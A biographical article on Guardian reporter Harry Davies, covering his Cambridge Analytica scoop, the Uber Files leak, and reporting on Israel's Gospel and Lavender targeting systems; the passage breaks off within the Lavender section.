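# Harry Davies, Guardian investigative reporter on data, surveillance and military AI

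## Joining the Guardian and the first Cambridge Analytica story, 2014 to 2018

Harry Davies is an investigations correspondent at the Guardian who reports mainly on surveillance, intelligence and warfare. He studied at Goldsmiths, University of London, and joined the paper in 2014 as a researcher, according to *Harry Davies*, his speaker biography for the International Journalism Festival. He had left by March 2018 but later returned as a reporter, and has since covered subjects including offshore finance, lobbying, the International Criminal Court and Israeli surveillance. The Society of Editors shortlisted him as journalist of the year for its 2022 awards. RCW Literary Agency's biography, *Harry Davies*, lists a book in progress for The Bodley Head and a first play, planned for Chichester Festival Theatre in autumn 2023. Both biographies credit him with uncovering, in 2015, the misuse of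 Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that sold psychological voter targeting to American campaigns, a story that began in his first year at the paper.

### From the tip to publication

Davies described how the story came about in a Guardian comment article, *Facebook told me it would act swiftly on data misuse* (26 March 2018). Shortly after the US midterm elections of November 2014, he received a tip about Strategic Communication Laboratories (SCL), a little-known British "election management" firm that was moving into American voter targeting with a new product and name. He then received a small cache of documents. In December 2014 he wrote to SCL to ask about its dealings with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. Kogan's company, Global Science Research (GSR), had apparently harvested personal information from tens of millions of Facebook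 users, and SCL had apparently acquired it.

SCL repeatedly refused to engage. Davies did not know which American campaign was using the data, few people had heard of the company, and he set the story aside, which he says he now regrets. In its complaint against Facebook, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2019), said Kogan last transferred data to SCL in May 2015, so an article the previous winter would have appeared while he was still handing data over.

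Davies returned to the story in autumn 2015, when a source pointed him to a Politico article that connected SCL with Cambridge Analytica, by then working for Ted Cruz, the Texas senator seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Davies now had a customer for the database. The article was probably "Cruz partners with donor's 'psychographic' firm", by Kenneth Vogel and Tarini Parti, published on 7 July 2015, which DeSmog's *Cambridge Analytica* lists among its references.

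The Guardian published the story on 11 December 2015 under the headline "Ted Cruz using firm that harvested data on millions of unwitting Facebook users". Leswing (2015) summarised the findings for Fortune the same day in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*. Kogan's company had paid people a dollar each to take a personality survey and give the company access to their Facebook profiles. It had also collected the same data about their friends, the vast majority of whom had never given permission. Cambridge Analytica was using the resulting profiles to target Cruz's online advertisements.

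### How the data were collected

Regulators later explained how the method worked, most fully in *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan*, a 2019 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The idea came from other researchers at Cambridge University, who had found that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict their scores on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

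Kogan already had a Facebook app, built for academic work in 2013. In April 2014 Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends, but it gave existing apps another year. This made Kogan an attractive partner. On 4 June 2014 Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, signed a contract with GSR on behalf of SCL.

The Guardian article described GSR recruiting people to take the survey through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. That was probably an early stage, because the FTC describes a small trial, after which the survey company Qualtrics recruited four waves of respondents over the summer of 2014 for a few dollars each.

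The survey asked respondents for access to their Facebook accounts, and half initially refused. Kogan, Nix and the firm then added an assurance that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each respondent's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that can be used to find their profile.

Once a respondent agreed, the app copied that person's gender, birthdate, city, likes and list of friends. It also copied each friend's name, gender, birthdate, city and likes, unless the friend had restricted such sharing in their privacy settings. The friends had answered no questions, so Kogan had to estimate their personalities. He trained an algorithm on the respondents' survey answers and likes to find which likes went with which traits, so that it could score a friend from likes alone. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a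 score.

In the last step, GSR compared names, birthdates and locations with SCL's voter files for 11 states so that it could link predicted personalities to real voters and their addresses. A second agreement, in January 2015, brought GSR £200,000 and extended the work to the other 39 states.

Friends made up nearly all of the total. The figures in circulation in March 2018 were about 270,000 app users and more than 50 million profiles, which gives

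50,000,000 ÷ 270,000 ≈ 185 profiles for every person who took the survey.

The 2015 article reported that the average user had around 340 friends, which multiplied by 270,000 respondents gives about 92 million. One would expect a lower total, since many respondents had friends in common and some friends had blocked apps. Facebook later estimated that the app had reached up to 87 million people worldwide.

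These numbers are roughly in line with a boast that Davies quoted in 2015. Kogan's business partner had claimed on LinkedIn that GSR owned "a massive data pool of 40+ million individuals across the United States". The FTC counted 50 to 65 million friends of the app's users, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. The boast may have overstated the number of usable American profiles and understated the total number of people whose data the app collected, but the rough scale of the affair was in print 27 months before it became a scandal.

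### The first answers

Rick Tyler, the Cruz campaign's spokesman, called Cambridge Analytica "the best in the field", in remarks that Voice Media Group later reprinted. He said he understood that the firm had acquired all its information legally and ethically, with the permission users give when they sign up to Facebook, though this was weak consent from users who had never heard of Kogan's app.

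Other Cruz campaign officials were more forthcoming in Hamburger (2015), *Cruz Campaign Credits Psychological Data, Analytics for Success*, which the Washington Post published three days after the Guardian's report. They said that the firm drew partly on Facebook data, including likes, and that this made its product particularly powerful. Hamburger also described how the scores were used to tailor messages. A voter who scored high for neuroticism might get a pro-gun message with a picture of a burglar breaking in, while one who scored high for openness might see a father taking his son duck hunting. In Iowa, before a 64-year-old grandmother had opened her door, a volunteer's phone showed that she was classified as a "stoic traditionalist", along with advice to be warm and to the point.

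The campaign later changed its account. In March 2018 Cruz said the firm had represented all its data as legally obtained, and his spokeswoman added that in 2015 the firm had assured the campaign that the press claims were false. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz says Cambridge Analytica told his presidential campaign its data use* (2018) reported both statements. They are hard to reconcile with what the campaign's officials had told Hamburger.

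Kevin Drum thought the Guardian's headline was wrong to blame Ted Cruz. In Mother Jones' *Don't Blame Ted Cruz for Facebook's Sins*, written the day the Guardian's story was published, he argued that every serious campaign profiled voters and that people were free to sell their own profiles for a dollar. He blamed Facebook for the exposure of their friends' data, because its default settings allowed it and the company knew that very few people ever change a default. Drum was largely right about responsibility, and the British regulator later fined Facebook on much the same ground. He was wrong that the story contained no big news. Facebook's rules had forbidden developers to sell user data since at least 2012, and the app's users had agreed to share theirs on a false assurance, though in December 2015 nobody had yet established that the assurance was false.

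Davies interviewed Nix in early 2016. Nix said that "hundreds of thousands of people across America" had taken the firm's questionnaires but denied that it had accessed their Facebook accounts. He dismissed complaints about privacy, saying that people who wanted it should not consent to give up their information. According to the FTC, Nix had signed the contract with GSR and had personally asked for particular Facebook data.

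Before publication, Davies asked Facebook's London press office several questions, including whether the company was concerned that political campaigns were exploiting highly personal data about its users. The press officers declined to comment on the record and sent a few background lines about a "clear data use policy". Hours after the article appeared, they asked for more information. That evening a senior employee in California emailed a statement that Facebook was investigating and would take "swift action" against companies that misused people's information. In the SEC's slightly different chronology, Facebook supplied the quotation for the article itself. Both accounts can be true if the Guardian added the statement to its web page the same day.

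### The money, and whether it bought anything

The December article put Cruz's payments to Cambridge Analytica at $750,000. Davies (2016) returned to the campaign's filings on 1 February, the day of the Iowa caucuses, in *Ted Cruz erased Trump's Iowa lead by spending millions on voter targeting*. He found that the campaign had paid the firm $3,055,990.95 in the last three months of 2015, around a fifth of its spending. The firm's final bill was more than $5.8 million.

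The February article also covered political donations by Robert Mercer, a hedge-fund billionaire who reportedly financed Cambridge Analytica. He had given $11 million to a pro-Cruz super PAC, a type of group that may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. The super PAC had itself paid Cambridge Analytica almost $350,000 since mid-November. Richard Skinner of the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, told Davies that a shared supplier was a traditional "red flag" for illegal coordination. Nix answered that the firm kept the staff, data and systems for each client physically and electronically separate.

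The headline claimed more than the reporting supported. Cruz rose in the Iowa polls while the money was being spent, but the article could not show that the targeting caused the rise, and it noted that Trump had since regained the lead. Cruz won Iowa that night, but his campaign already had little confidence in the firm. *Cloak and Data* (Kroll, 2018) reported that Cruz's head of research had asked for months about Ripon, the all-in-one campaign software that Cambridge Analytica had sold them. In August 2015 a Cambridge Analytica consultant told him that Ripon "doesn't exist", and resigned. Former campaign staff said they could not dismiss the firm because the Mercers would have objected, so they cut back its role. Kroll also found that a voter whom Nix featured in later sales talks as a persuadable Iowan lived in North Carolina.

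### Why the scandal came in 2018

For two years little happened in public. Senator Ted Cruz, the customer in the 2015 story, lost the nomination, and Davies admits that he, like Facebook, did not foresee how significant the dataset would become. After Cruz dropped out, the Mercers and their firm, Cambridge Analytica, moved to Donald Trump's campaign. When Trump won, reporters began asking Facebook what its investigation had found. Early in 2017 its press staff pointed them to Cambridge Analytica's statement that it did not use Facebook data. In March they said the inquiry had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing". The SEC called both answers misleading because Facebook had long since confirmed the transfer and judged it a violation.

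In March 2018 an insider, Christopher Wylie, told the Observer, the Guardian's sister paper: "We exploited Facebook to harvest millions of people's profiles." Wylie had helped launch Cambridge Analytica and had worked with Kogan to get the data. The Observer's report, by Carole Cadwalladr and Emma Graham-Harrison, also drew on documents, and the New York Times published alongside it. Both Facebook and Cambridge Analytica had threatened to sue over the coverage, according to Techdirt's *Both Facebook And Cambridge Analytica Threatened To Sue Journalists*. Facebook tried to pre-empt the coverage with a post on Friday 16 March announcing that it had suspended the firm and acknowledging the violation. The following Monday, a British television channel broadcast secretly filmed footage of Nix discussing how to entrap politicians with bribes and sex workers. By the end of that week Facebook's shares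 had fallen from $185.09 to $159.39, about 14 percent.

Vogel and Parti had already connected Cruz with the firm, but Davies was the first to report that its profiles were based on Facebook data taken from people without their consent. UC Davis' *Cambridge Analytica*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, credits him with this and lists McKenzie Funk's reporting next, in November 2016. Unlike Davies in 2015, the Observer and the New York Times had a named witness who could say what the data were for, and grounds to think that the firm had never deleted them all. Damian Collins, who chaired the House of Commons inquiry into disinformation, told Canadian parliamentarians, in proceedings reproduced on openparliament.ca, that he did not think Facebook would have asked any questions without Davies's article.

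### What Facebook knew, and what it paid

The documents mostly support Collins's account. In September 2015, before the article appeared, employees in Facebook's political advertising group asked for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica was "scraping" the site (copying public profile data by automated means), and one called it a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company". When a court agreement forced the release of these emails, Facebook's deputy general counsel, Grewal, argued in *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion* (2019) that the emails concerned a separate, unconfirmed rumour and that the company learned of Kogan's sale only in December 2015.

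The SEC, which had no reason to favour Facebook, gives the same date. On the day the Guardian published, a Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had given the firm personality scores. The emails are also consistent with that date. CBS News' *Facebook Staff Had Concerns About 'Sketchy' Cambridge Analytica Year Before 2016 Election* quotes one in which an employee asks colleagues to speed up their review because the firm "is now a PR issue".

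Some weaker evidence suggests that Facebook knew earlier. Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, told MPs in the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2018) that senior people at Facebook "were aware of that breach in 2014-15", but she did not name a document or a month. She had found no evidence that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, knew. Kogan testified to the US Senate that he and his business partner, Joseph Chancellor, had discussed their activities with Facebook and that nobody there seemed worried. Facebook hired Chancellor in November 2015, a month before the story broke. This evidence suggests that the company could have found out sooner, but it does not show that anyone there knew of the sale.

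Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, and largely relied on their word that they had done so. In June 2016 Kogan admitted that he had handed over names, birthdays, locations and likes as well as scores, contrary to what he and the firm had said the previous December. More than 30 Facebook employees eventually knew of the violation. Cambridge Analytica did not certify that it had deleted everything until April 2017, and its staff were still removing a database called "kogan_import" around that time. According to Quartz's *Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica was misusing users' data three years ago*, Wylie said Facebook had asked him only to tick a box on a form and post it back.

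Britain imposed the first penalty in October 2018, when Denham's office fined Facebook £500,000. This was the maximum under the law then in force and equal to about six minutes of the company's revenue that year. Facebook protested that nobody had found evidence of Kogan sharing British users' data with Cambridge Analytica. Denham agreed but said the fine was for letting developers take people's information without their informed consent and then failing to keep it safe.

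In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook a record $5 billion. Facebook also agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had told investors that data misuse was a hypothetical risk when it knew of a real case. BusinessLIVE's *Facebook to pay $100m fine over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of users' data* (2019) reported that Facebook neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing in the SEC settlement. That December the FTC found unanimously that Cambridge Analytica, bankrupt since 2018, had deceived Facebook users, according to LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019).

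*The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had agreed in August 2026 to pay 46 states and two territories $459.3 million over the Cambridge Analytica affair, as part of a $17 billion settlement about harm to children. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion. *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes that award as arising from the Cambridge Analytica case.

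### The regulator's verdict on the methods

Denham's investigators seized 700 terabytes of material and tried to reconstruct what the firm had done with it. In its final letter to Parliament, her office, the ICO (2020), reported that most of the data science ran on free, widely used software libraries and that investigators saw no proprietary technology in it. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". The firm's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public. The claim to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans appeared to be an exaggeration. Investigators could not determine whether any particular campaign had used any particular part of Kogan's data.

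Davies had also raised a suspicion in his 2018 article about the firm's role in Britain's EU referendum. He recalled Nix refusing to say whether it was working for the Leave side, and noted SCL's ties to AggregateIQ, a digital firm that received 40 percent of the Vote Leave campaign's spending. In the letter, the ICO confirmed that SCL and AggregateIQ were very close, but concluded that the data Kogan had passed to SCL could not have played a part in the referendum because they concerned American voters.

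The privacy complaint holds even if the predictions were poor, because people still lost control of their information. The argument with which Davies closed that article holds too. Facebook had rejected the term "data breach" because, it said, "everyone involved" had consented, and Davies thought this was the same logic he had heard from Nix. He also recalled Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, telling investors in January 2016 that the election was "a big deal in terms of ad spend" and that advertisers could target voters by congressional district, interest or demographics. Kogan took a copy of the data from Facebook, while advertisers who use Facebook's own tools pay for targeting and never see the profiles, but Davies thought the similarity between the two businesses mattered more. He wrote that parts of the affair might be surprising, but that the "routine exploitation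 of information about our lives" was what powered Facebook.

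## The return to the Guardian and the Uber Files, 2018 to 2023

When Davies wrote about Facebook in March 2018, the Guardian described him as a former researcher at the paper. By July 2022 he was back at the paper, on its investigations team. The exact date of his return is unclear, because neither the International Journalism Festival nor RCW Literary Agency gives one.

RCW lists Davies's subjects in these years as intelligence, security, surveillance, white-collar crime, offshore finance and lobbying. The Uber Files, a series about the ride-hailing company's expansion between 2013 and 2017, covered many of these subjects. On 10 July 2022 Harry Davies, Simon Goodley, Felicity Lawrence, Paul Lewis and Lisa O'Carroll published the lead article, *Uber Broke Laws, Duped Police and Secretly Lobbied Governments, Leak Reveals*. The byline is alphabetical, so Davies's name coming first does not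 show that he led the work. Another 14 people are named in the reporting credits, including Rob Davies, a different Guardian reporter, who co-wrote the paper's articles on how Uber evaded the police.

### How the Guardian got the files

The source of the Uber Files was Mark MacGann, Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016. By 2021 he had concluded that drivers were not getting the deal he had described to governments on the company's behalf. Uber attracted drivers with bonuses that it later withdrew. In Cape Town a bonus of $4 a trip fell to almost nothing between 2014 and 2015. Uber said that such incentives were common in growing businesses and that it adjusted them as a market matured.

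MacGann recalled in Nieman Reports' *'I Felt That I Had to Correct the Record'* that he first agreed to work with a European reporting consortium, after a Paris lawyer who represented Uber drivers introduced him to it. He cancelled the agreement when a journalist from the consortium's French partner came to his house expecting to drive away with his computers, hard drives and notebooks. He then got a call with Nick Hopkins, the Guardian's head of investigations at the time, through a friend whose sister worked at the paper. Hopkins never asked what he had, but explained what usually happens to whistleblowers and how the paper would treat him.

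In January 2022 MacGann met Guardian journalists in Geneva, bringing two suitcases of devices and papers, according to Columbia Journalism Review. He then spent about six months helping the team navigate the material. The paper now had Uber's internal messages and a senior executive who had written some of them, whereas Davies had begun the Cambridge Analytica story with a small cache of documents and a company that would not talk.

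The Guardian shared the leaked files through the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit newsroom and network in Washington. The leak came to more than 124,000 documents, or 18.69 GB, according to ICIJ's *Frequently asked questions about the Uber Files*. More than 83,000 of them were emails and chat messages. More than 180 journalists at over 40 outlets in 29 countries worked on the files.

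The Guardian named MacGann as the source a day after the first articles appeared. Until then, he appeared in the coverage only as one of the executives involved, and his parents rang from Ireland to ask whether he had done something wrong. He thinks he and the journalists should have handled this differently, but accepts that they had to guard against leaks.

### Breaking taxi laws

Uber usually started operating in a new market and argued about the law afterwards. In 2014 Bartek Kwiatkowski, a consultant working on the Polish launch, asked MacGann for guidance. MacGann replied that there were no case studies as such, and that Uber would launch and a regulatory and legal "shitstorm" would follow.

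In 2014, while authorities in Thailand and India were trying to shut Uber down, Nairi Hourdajian, its head of global communications, told a colleague that "we're just fucking illegal". In emails, staff referred to the company's "other than legal status" in countries including Turkey, South Africa, Spain and Sweden.

Uber replied that when it started there were no ridesharing regulations anywhere, and that transport laws were out of date for the smartphone era. That may be a fair description of Poland, where Kwiatkowski said the team had long discussions about how to deal with the existing law. It is a weaker defence in France, where parliament passed a law regulating Uber in 2014 and the company kept UberPOP, its cheap service with unlicensed drivers, running until July 2015. It also does not fit the messages, in which executives called the company illegal rather than unregulated. MacGann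 later said the same in public. "We all knew we were breaking the rules," he told a technology conference in Lisbon, in remarks that Taylor (2022) reported for Fortune in *'I want to know where the investors were.'*

### The kill switch

Some of Uber's methods for evading investigators were already public, but ICIJ found that the company had used them far more widely than anyone had reported. The most important was the "kill switch", a way of cutting off an office's computers during a raid.

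The documents that investigators wanted were on Uber's servers elsewhere, so the company could block access to them by disconnecting an office. When police or inspectors arrived, an executive or company lawyer asked technical staff to do this, and nobody in the building could then use the laptops there to open Uber's systems. In November 2014, when French inspectors entered the Paris office, the Uber lawyer Zac de Kievit messaged an engineer in Denmark, "Please kill access now".

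Uber used the switch during raids in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Romania, Hungary and India. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive, ordered its use himself as police were arriving at the Amsterdam office. Dutch authorities detained de Kievit and fined him €750 for failing to comply with an official order. During another Paris raid, in March 2015, about 25 officers were trying to get into the laptops when MacGann reported that access had been cut and "the police won't be able to get much if anything". In India, managers used the switch to cut off their own local staff's access. One manager wrote that this made it "practically impossible" for the staff to hand over information "despite their willingness to do so".

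Kalanick's spokeswoman, Devon Spurgeon, said that such protocols were common business practice and protected intellectual property and customers' privacy. She said that they deleted no data and that Uber's legal department had approved them. Uber said that every company could lock a lost laptop remotely, but that nobody should have used such software against legitimate regulators and that the company had stopped doing so in 2017. MacGann said he had acted on express orders from San Francisco.

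Spurgeon may be right that no data were lost, and investigators could have asked for them later. But a surprise raid is meant to give the company no time to choose what to show, and MacGann's message from Paris suggests that executives understood this well.

Uber also tried to identify officials who were ordering cars to gather evidence, and showed them a fake version of the app in which cars appeared on the map but never came. In Denmark, staff discussed "blackout geofences", areas around police stations where the app would not work properly unless an employee had cleared the user. In Brussels, where the authorities recruited mystery shoppers to catch drivers, Uber discussed having its own staff sign up as shoppers under false names to get warning of the next operation.

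### Using violence against drivers

Taxi drivers in several countries attacked Uber drivers, and Uber executives discussed how the company could benefit. In January 2016, during taxi strikes and riots in Paris, Kalanick wanted Uber drivers to hold a counter-protest. Colleagues warned him that "extreme right thugs" had joined the taxi protesters and wanted a fight. His reply is the best-known message: "I think it's worth it. Violence guarantee[s] success."

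Spurgeon said that Kalanick had never suggested taking advantage of violence at the expense of drivers' safety. In the same message, Kalanick agreed that they had to think through the right time and place, and MacGann had promised to "keep folks safe". The exchange shows that Kalanick saw an advantage in violence and accepted the risk of it, but it does not show that he wanted drivers to be hurt.

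The evidence from the Netherlands is clearer. In March 2015 masked men attacked Uber drivers in Amsterdam with knuckle-dusters and a hammer. Uber's staff encouraged the victims to go to the police, and the police reports then reached De Telegraaf, the leading Dutch daily. A manager wrote that they would appear on its front page "without our fingerprint". The plan was to "keep the violence narrative going for a few days", then offer the government a solution that suited Uber. MacGann, who later exposed the tactic, praised the staff for this.

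### Macron and the lobbying campaign

Uber proposed to spend $90 million on lobbying and public relations in 2016. It worked with an advisory firm to draw up lists of more than 1,850 politicians, officials, think tanks and citizens' groups that Uber hoped to influence. By ICIJ's count, Uber's executives met officials and politicians over 100 times in the three years from 2014, and a dozen of these were undisclosed meetings with the European Commission. The company kept its own taxes down by routing profits through Bermuda, and sought to distract governments from those taxes by offering to help collect its drivers' income tax.

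Davies and Jon Henley wrote the Guardian's article on Uber's most prominent ally, Emmanuel Macron. Macron became France's economy minister in August 2014, and his ministry oversaw the consumer protection agency that was investigating UberPOP. The French newspaper Le Monde found more than a dozen contacts between Uber and Macron or his aides over the next 18 months. In July 2015 Macron told Kalanick that the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, had accepted a "deal" and that he would amend the law himself. Uber suspended UberPOP that evening. Cazeneuve later said he had never heard of any deal. Uber said that it had closed the service because of violence and had not received easier rules in return.

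That October the police authority in Marseille suspended UberX, Uber's most popular service, in the city centre and around the airport and station. MacGann texted Macron the next day. Macron replied that he would look into it personally and asked him to stay calm. The same evening the local police chief promised to clarify the order, and 12 days later a new version banned only unlicensed drivers. In an internal bulletin, Uber attributed the reversal to "intense pressure from Uber", while the Marseille authorities denied that Macron's ministry had pressured them. The timing is suspicious, but ICIJ cited no message from the ministry to Marseille, and Uber's lobbyists had an obvious reason to claim credit. Macron, by then president, said in July 2022 that he was proud of having supported the company and would do it again.

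European Commission rules barred Neelie Kroes, a former vice-president, from lobbying former colleagues for 18 months after she left office in 2014, and the Commission refused her request to join Uber's advisory board early. During that period, according to the files, she pressed a Dutch minister and other members of the government to make the regulator and police "back off" from Uber's Amsterdam office. MacGann reminded colleagues that her name "should never figure on a document". She joined the board after the period ended, and Uber offered her $200,000 to chair it. Kroes denied having any role at the company before then. Talking to Dutch ministers may not have broken the ban, which covered only lobbying the Commission, but the rules also required former commissioners to act with integrity and discretion.

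Uber's access to politicians did not always get it what it wanted. Olaf Scholz, then mayor of Hamburg, insisted that the company pay drivers a minimum wage, and an Uber executive called him "a real comedian".

### The attack on MacGann

Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's spokeswoman, admitted "mistakes" and "missteps". She said that 90 percent of current employees had joined since Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, and asked the public to judge the company by the five years since. Uber also argued that the story was old because thousands of articles, several books and a television series had already covered its conduct. Its general reputation was already known, but Macron's texts and much of the detail about the kill switch were new.

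Spurgeon, speaking for Kalanick, went further, questioning whether the documents were authentic and complaining that ICIJ had refused to let her review them. Her doubts carry little weight, because Uber, which could check its own executives' messages, responded as though the documents were real. Hazelbaker said there was "much our former CEO said" that Uber would not condone today.

When MacGann came forward, Uber attacked his motives. It said he had praised the company when he left, but later fought a legal battle over a bonus he said it owed him and won a large payout. It said he had felt compelled to blow the whistle "only after his cheque cleared". MacGann acknowledged his personal grievances but said that Uber had not yet paid him in full and that he had first contacted the Guardian months before any settlement, which, if true, means he was not waiting for the money. His motives matter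 less because Kalanick, Hourdajian and others wrote the most damaging messages themselves, so the story does not depend on his word.

MacGann says Uber's lawyers wrote to his lawyer the same day, threatening to sue under a confidentiality clause that set a penalty of €30,000 a day, backdated to January. He put the total at more than €40 million, but 190 days at that rate would come to €5.7 million. Journalists at the Guardian and the Washington Post told Uber that a lawsuit would be front-page news. Uber had neither sued nor withdrawn the threat when MacGann spoke to Nieman Reports.

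### The inquiries that followed

France's National Assembly set up a commission of inquiry in response to the Uber Files. MacGann testified in March 2023, and Khosrowshahi was the last witness. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2023) records that the commission met on 11 July, after six months of work, to vote on a report by Danielle Simonnet, a left-wing opposition member. The commission's chair, Benjamin Haddad, belonged to Macron's party. According to ICIJ, the report condemned a "privileged" and "opaque" relationship between Uber and Macron and his cabinet, and said the French system could not measure or prevent private influence on public decisions. It also found that Uber had not kept its promises to create jobs.

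A special committee of the Brussels parliament was more lenient, finding no "illegal or unauthorised practices" by members of the Brussels government and no illegal lobbying by either Uber or the taxi trade, according to Belga News Agency's *Uber Files committee finds no illegal practices by Brussels government members*. This is compatible with the French verdict, which mainly criticised secrecy, because a minister's secret meetings can be legal.

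The leak is harder to credit with new legislation, because the European Commission had proposed in December 2021 to reclassify many platform workers as employees, before MacGann handed over his suitcases. He told the French commission that France was helping to weaken the proposed rules. The EU adopted a version of them in 2024.

### The play and the book

Davies was shortlisted as journalist of the year for 2022. In autumn 2023, Chichester Festival Theatre staged his first play, *The Inquiry*, in which a judge is about to publish her findings on a public health disaster and an ambitious justice secretary tries to hide his part in it. Carr (2023), in *The Inquiry at Chichester's Minerva Theatre*, admired the play's detailed knowledge of politics but found it "dramatically rather stagnant". Davies is also writing a book for The Bodley Head, but RCW doesn't give its subject or publication date.

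## Israeli targeting systems and spying on the International Criminal Court, 2023 to 2024

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel and killed around 1,200 people, and Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. Within two months, Davies was reporting on how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) chose what to bomb. His first article followed an investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language sister outlet, Local Call. By April 2024, +972 was sharing testimony with the Guardian before publication. In May, the three outlets published a joint investigation of Israeli spying on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which prosecutes individuals for war crimes and similar offences.

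### The Gospel

On 1 December 2023, the day after +972's investigation appeared, Davies, Bethan McKernan and Dan Sabbagh published the Guardian's account of the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures as bombing targets. The IDF had already acknowledged the system in a press release of 2 November, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* (2023). The IDF said that the system extracted intelligence automatically and produced a recommendation for an analyst, with the goal of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification of the target.

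The Washington Post described the process in more detail in December 2024, after interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's systems. Intercepted communications, satellite footage and social media data go into a database that soldiers call "the pool". Hundreds of algorithms search it for different clues. One searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. The Gospel combines the algorithms' estimates and gives the coordinates of a possible target. An analyst vets the recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the "target bank", a list of places and people to attack.

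The recommended targets were not limited to tunnels and rocket launchers. Drawing on press reports, Human Rights Watch (2024) said they also included the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the IDF bombed to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

Human Rights Watch also credits the Guardian and the Post with details of a related tool that used mobile phone signals to estimate how much of the population had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. A soldier told the Post how his unit used similar data before a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, a light turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died,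 so the light would have been green even if half the residents had stayed but only half of those had a working phone.

The best-known figure for the speed of the new targeting operation comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, who spoke to Ynetnews in June 2023, before the war that began that October. He said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but in the May 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day, and the IDF attacked half of them. Over that war's 11 days, this would be about 1,100 targets and 550 attacks. An officer of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, said data science had helped the IDF hit 450 targets in the same war, so Kochavi's claim is at least plausible. But he was comparing ordinary years with days of war, and analysts had built the old target bank slowly, confirming each entry with at least two independent sources.

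Some specialists doubted that the Gospel could do what the press described. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London defence institute RUSI, argued that such a system would have to weigh the reliability of many types of data, build a usable target and estimate civilian deaths, and that this would put it far ahead of anything other militaries had deployed. He thought it more likely that software found patterns and people created the targets. The Post's account partly supports him, since the Gospel turned out to be a layer on top of many narrow tools. But it did produce coordinates, which Sylvia had thought unlikely.

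### Lavender

Lavender scores people rather than buildings. Yuval Abraham, a Jerusalem journalist who writes for +972 and Local Call, learned about it from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). On 3 April 2024, +972 published Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) and the Guardian published McKernan and Davies's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Both articles relied on testimony Abraham had gathered, so neither independently confirms the other.

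In earlier wars, the officers said, the IDF bombed people in their family homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff first had to identify each target and establish where he lived and when he was home. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes. Staff could research a few dozen people by hand but not tens of thousands, most of whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

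Lavender made the longer list possible. The IDF trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, to identify characteristics they shared. These could include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Lavender then looked for these characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

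Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, used "positive unlabeled learning", which trains software on data about confirmed militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. Without confirmed civilians to learn from, the software can easily flag people who resemble militants for innocent reasons. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled a militant's. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, which would have made such mistakes more common.

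Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The IDF then let officers act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the error rate was the same across the whole list, the number of people Lavender wrongly marked was

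37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700.

The IDF did not necessarily attack all of them. But the list may have contained more errors than the test suggested, because staff may have tested a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, and a lower threshold adds people with weaker links to Hamas. The test also covered only whether Lavender had identified a militant, not whether the IDF then found him. B. said most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, whom the IDF then bombed at home with his family.

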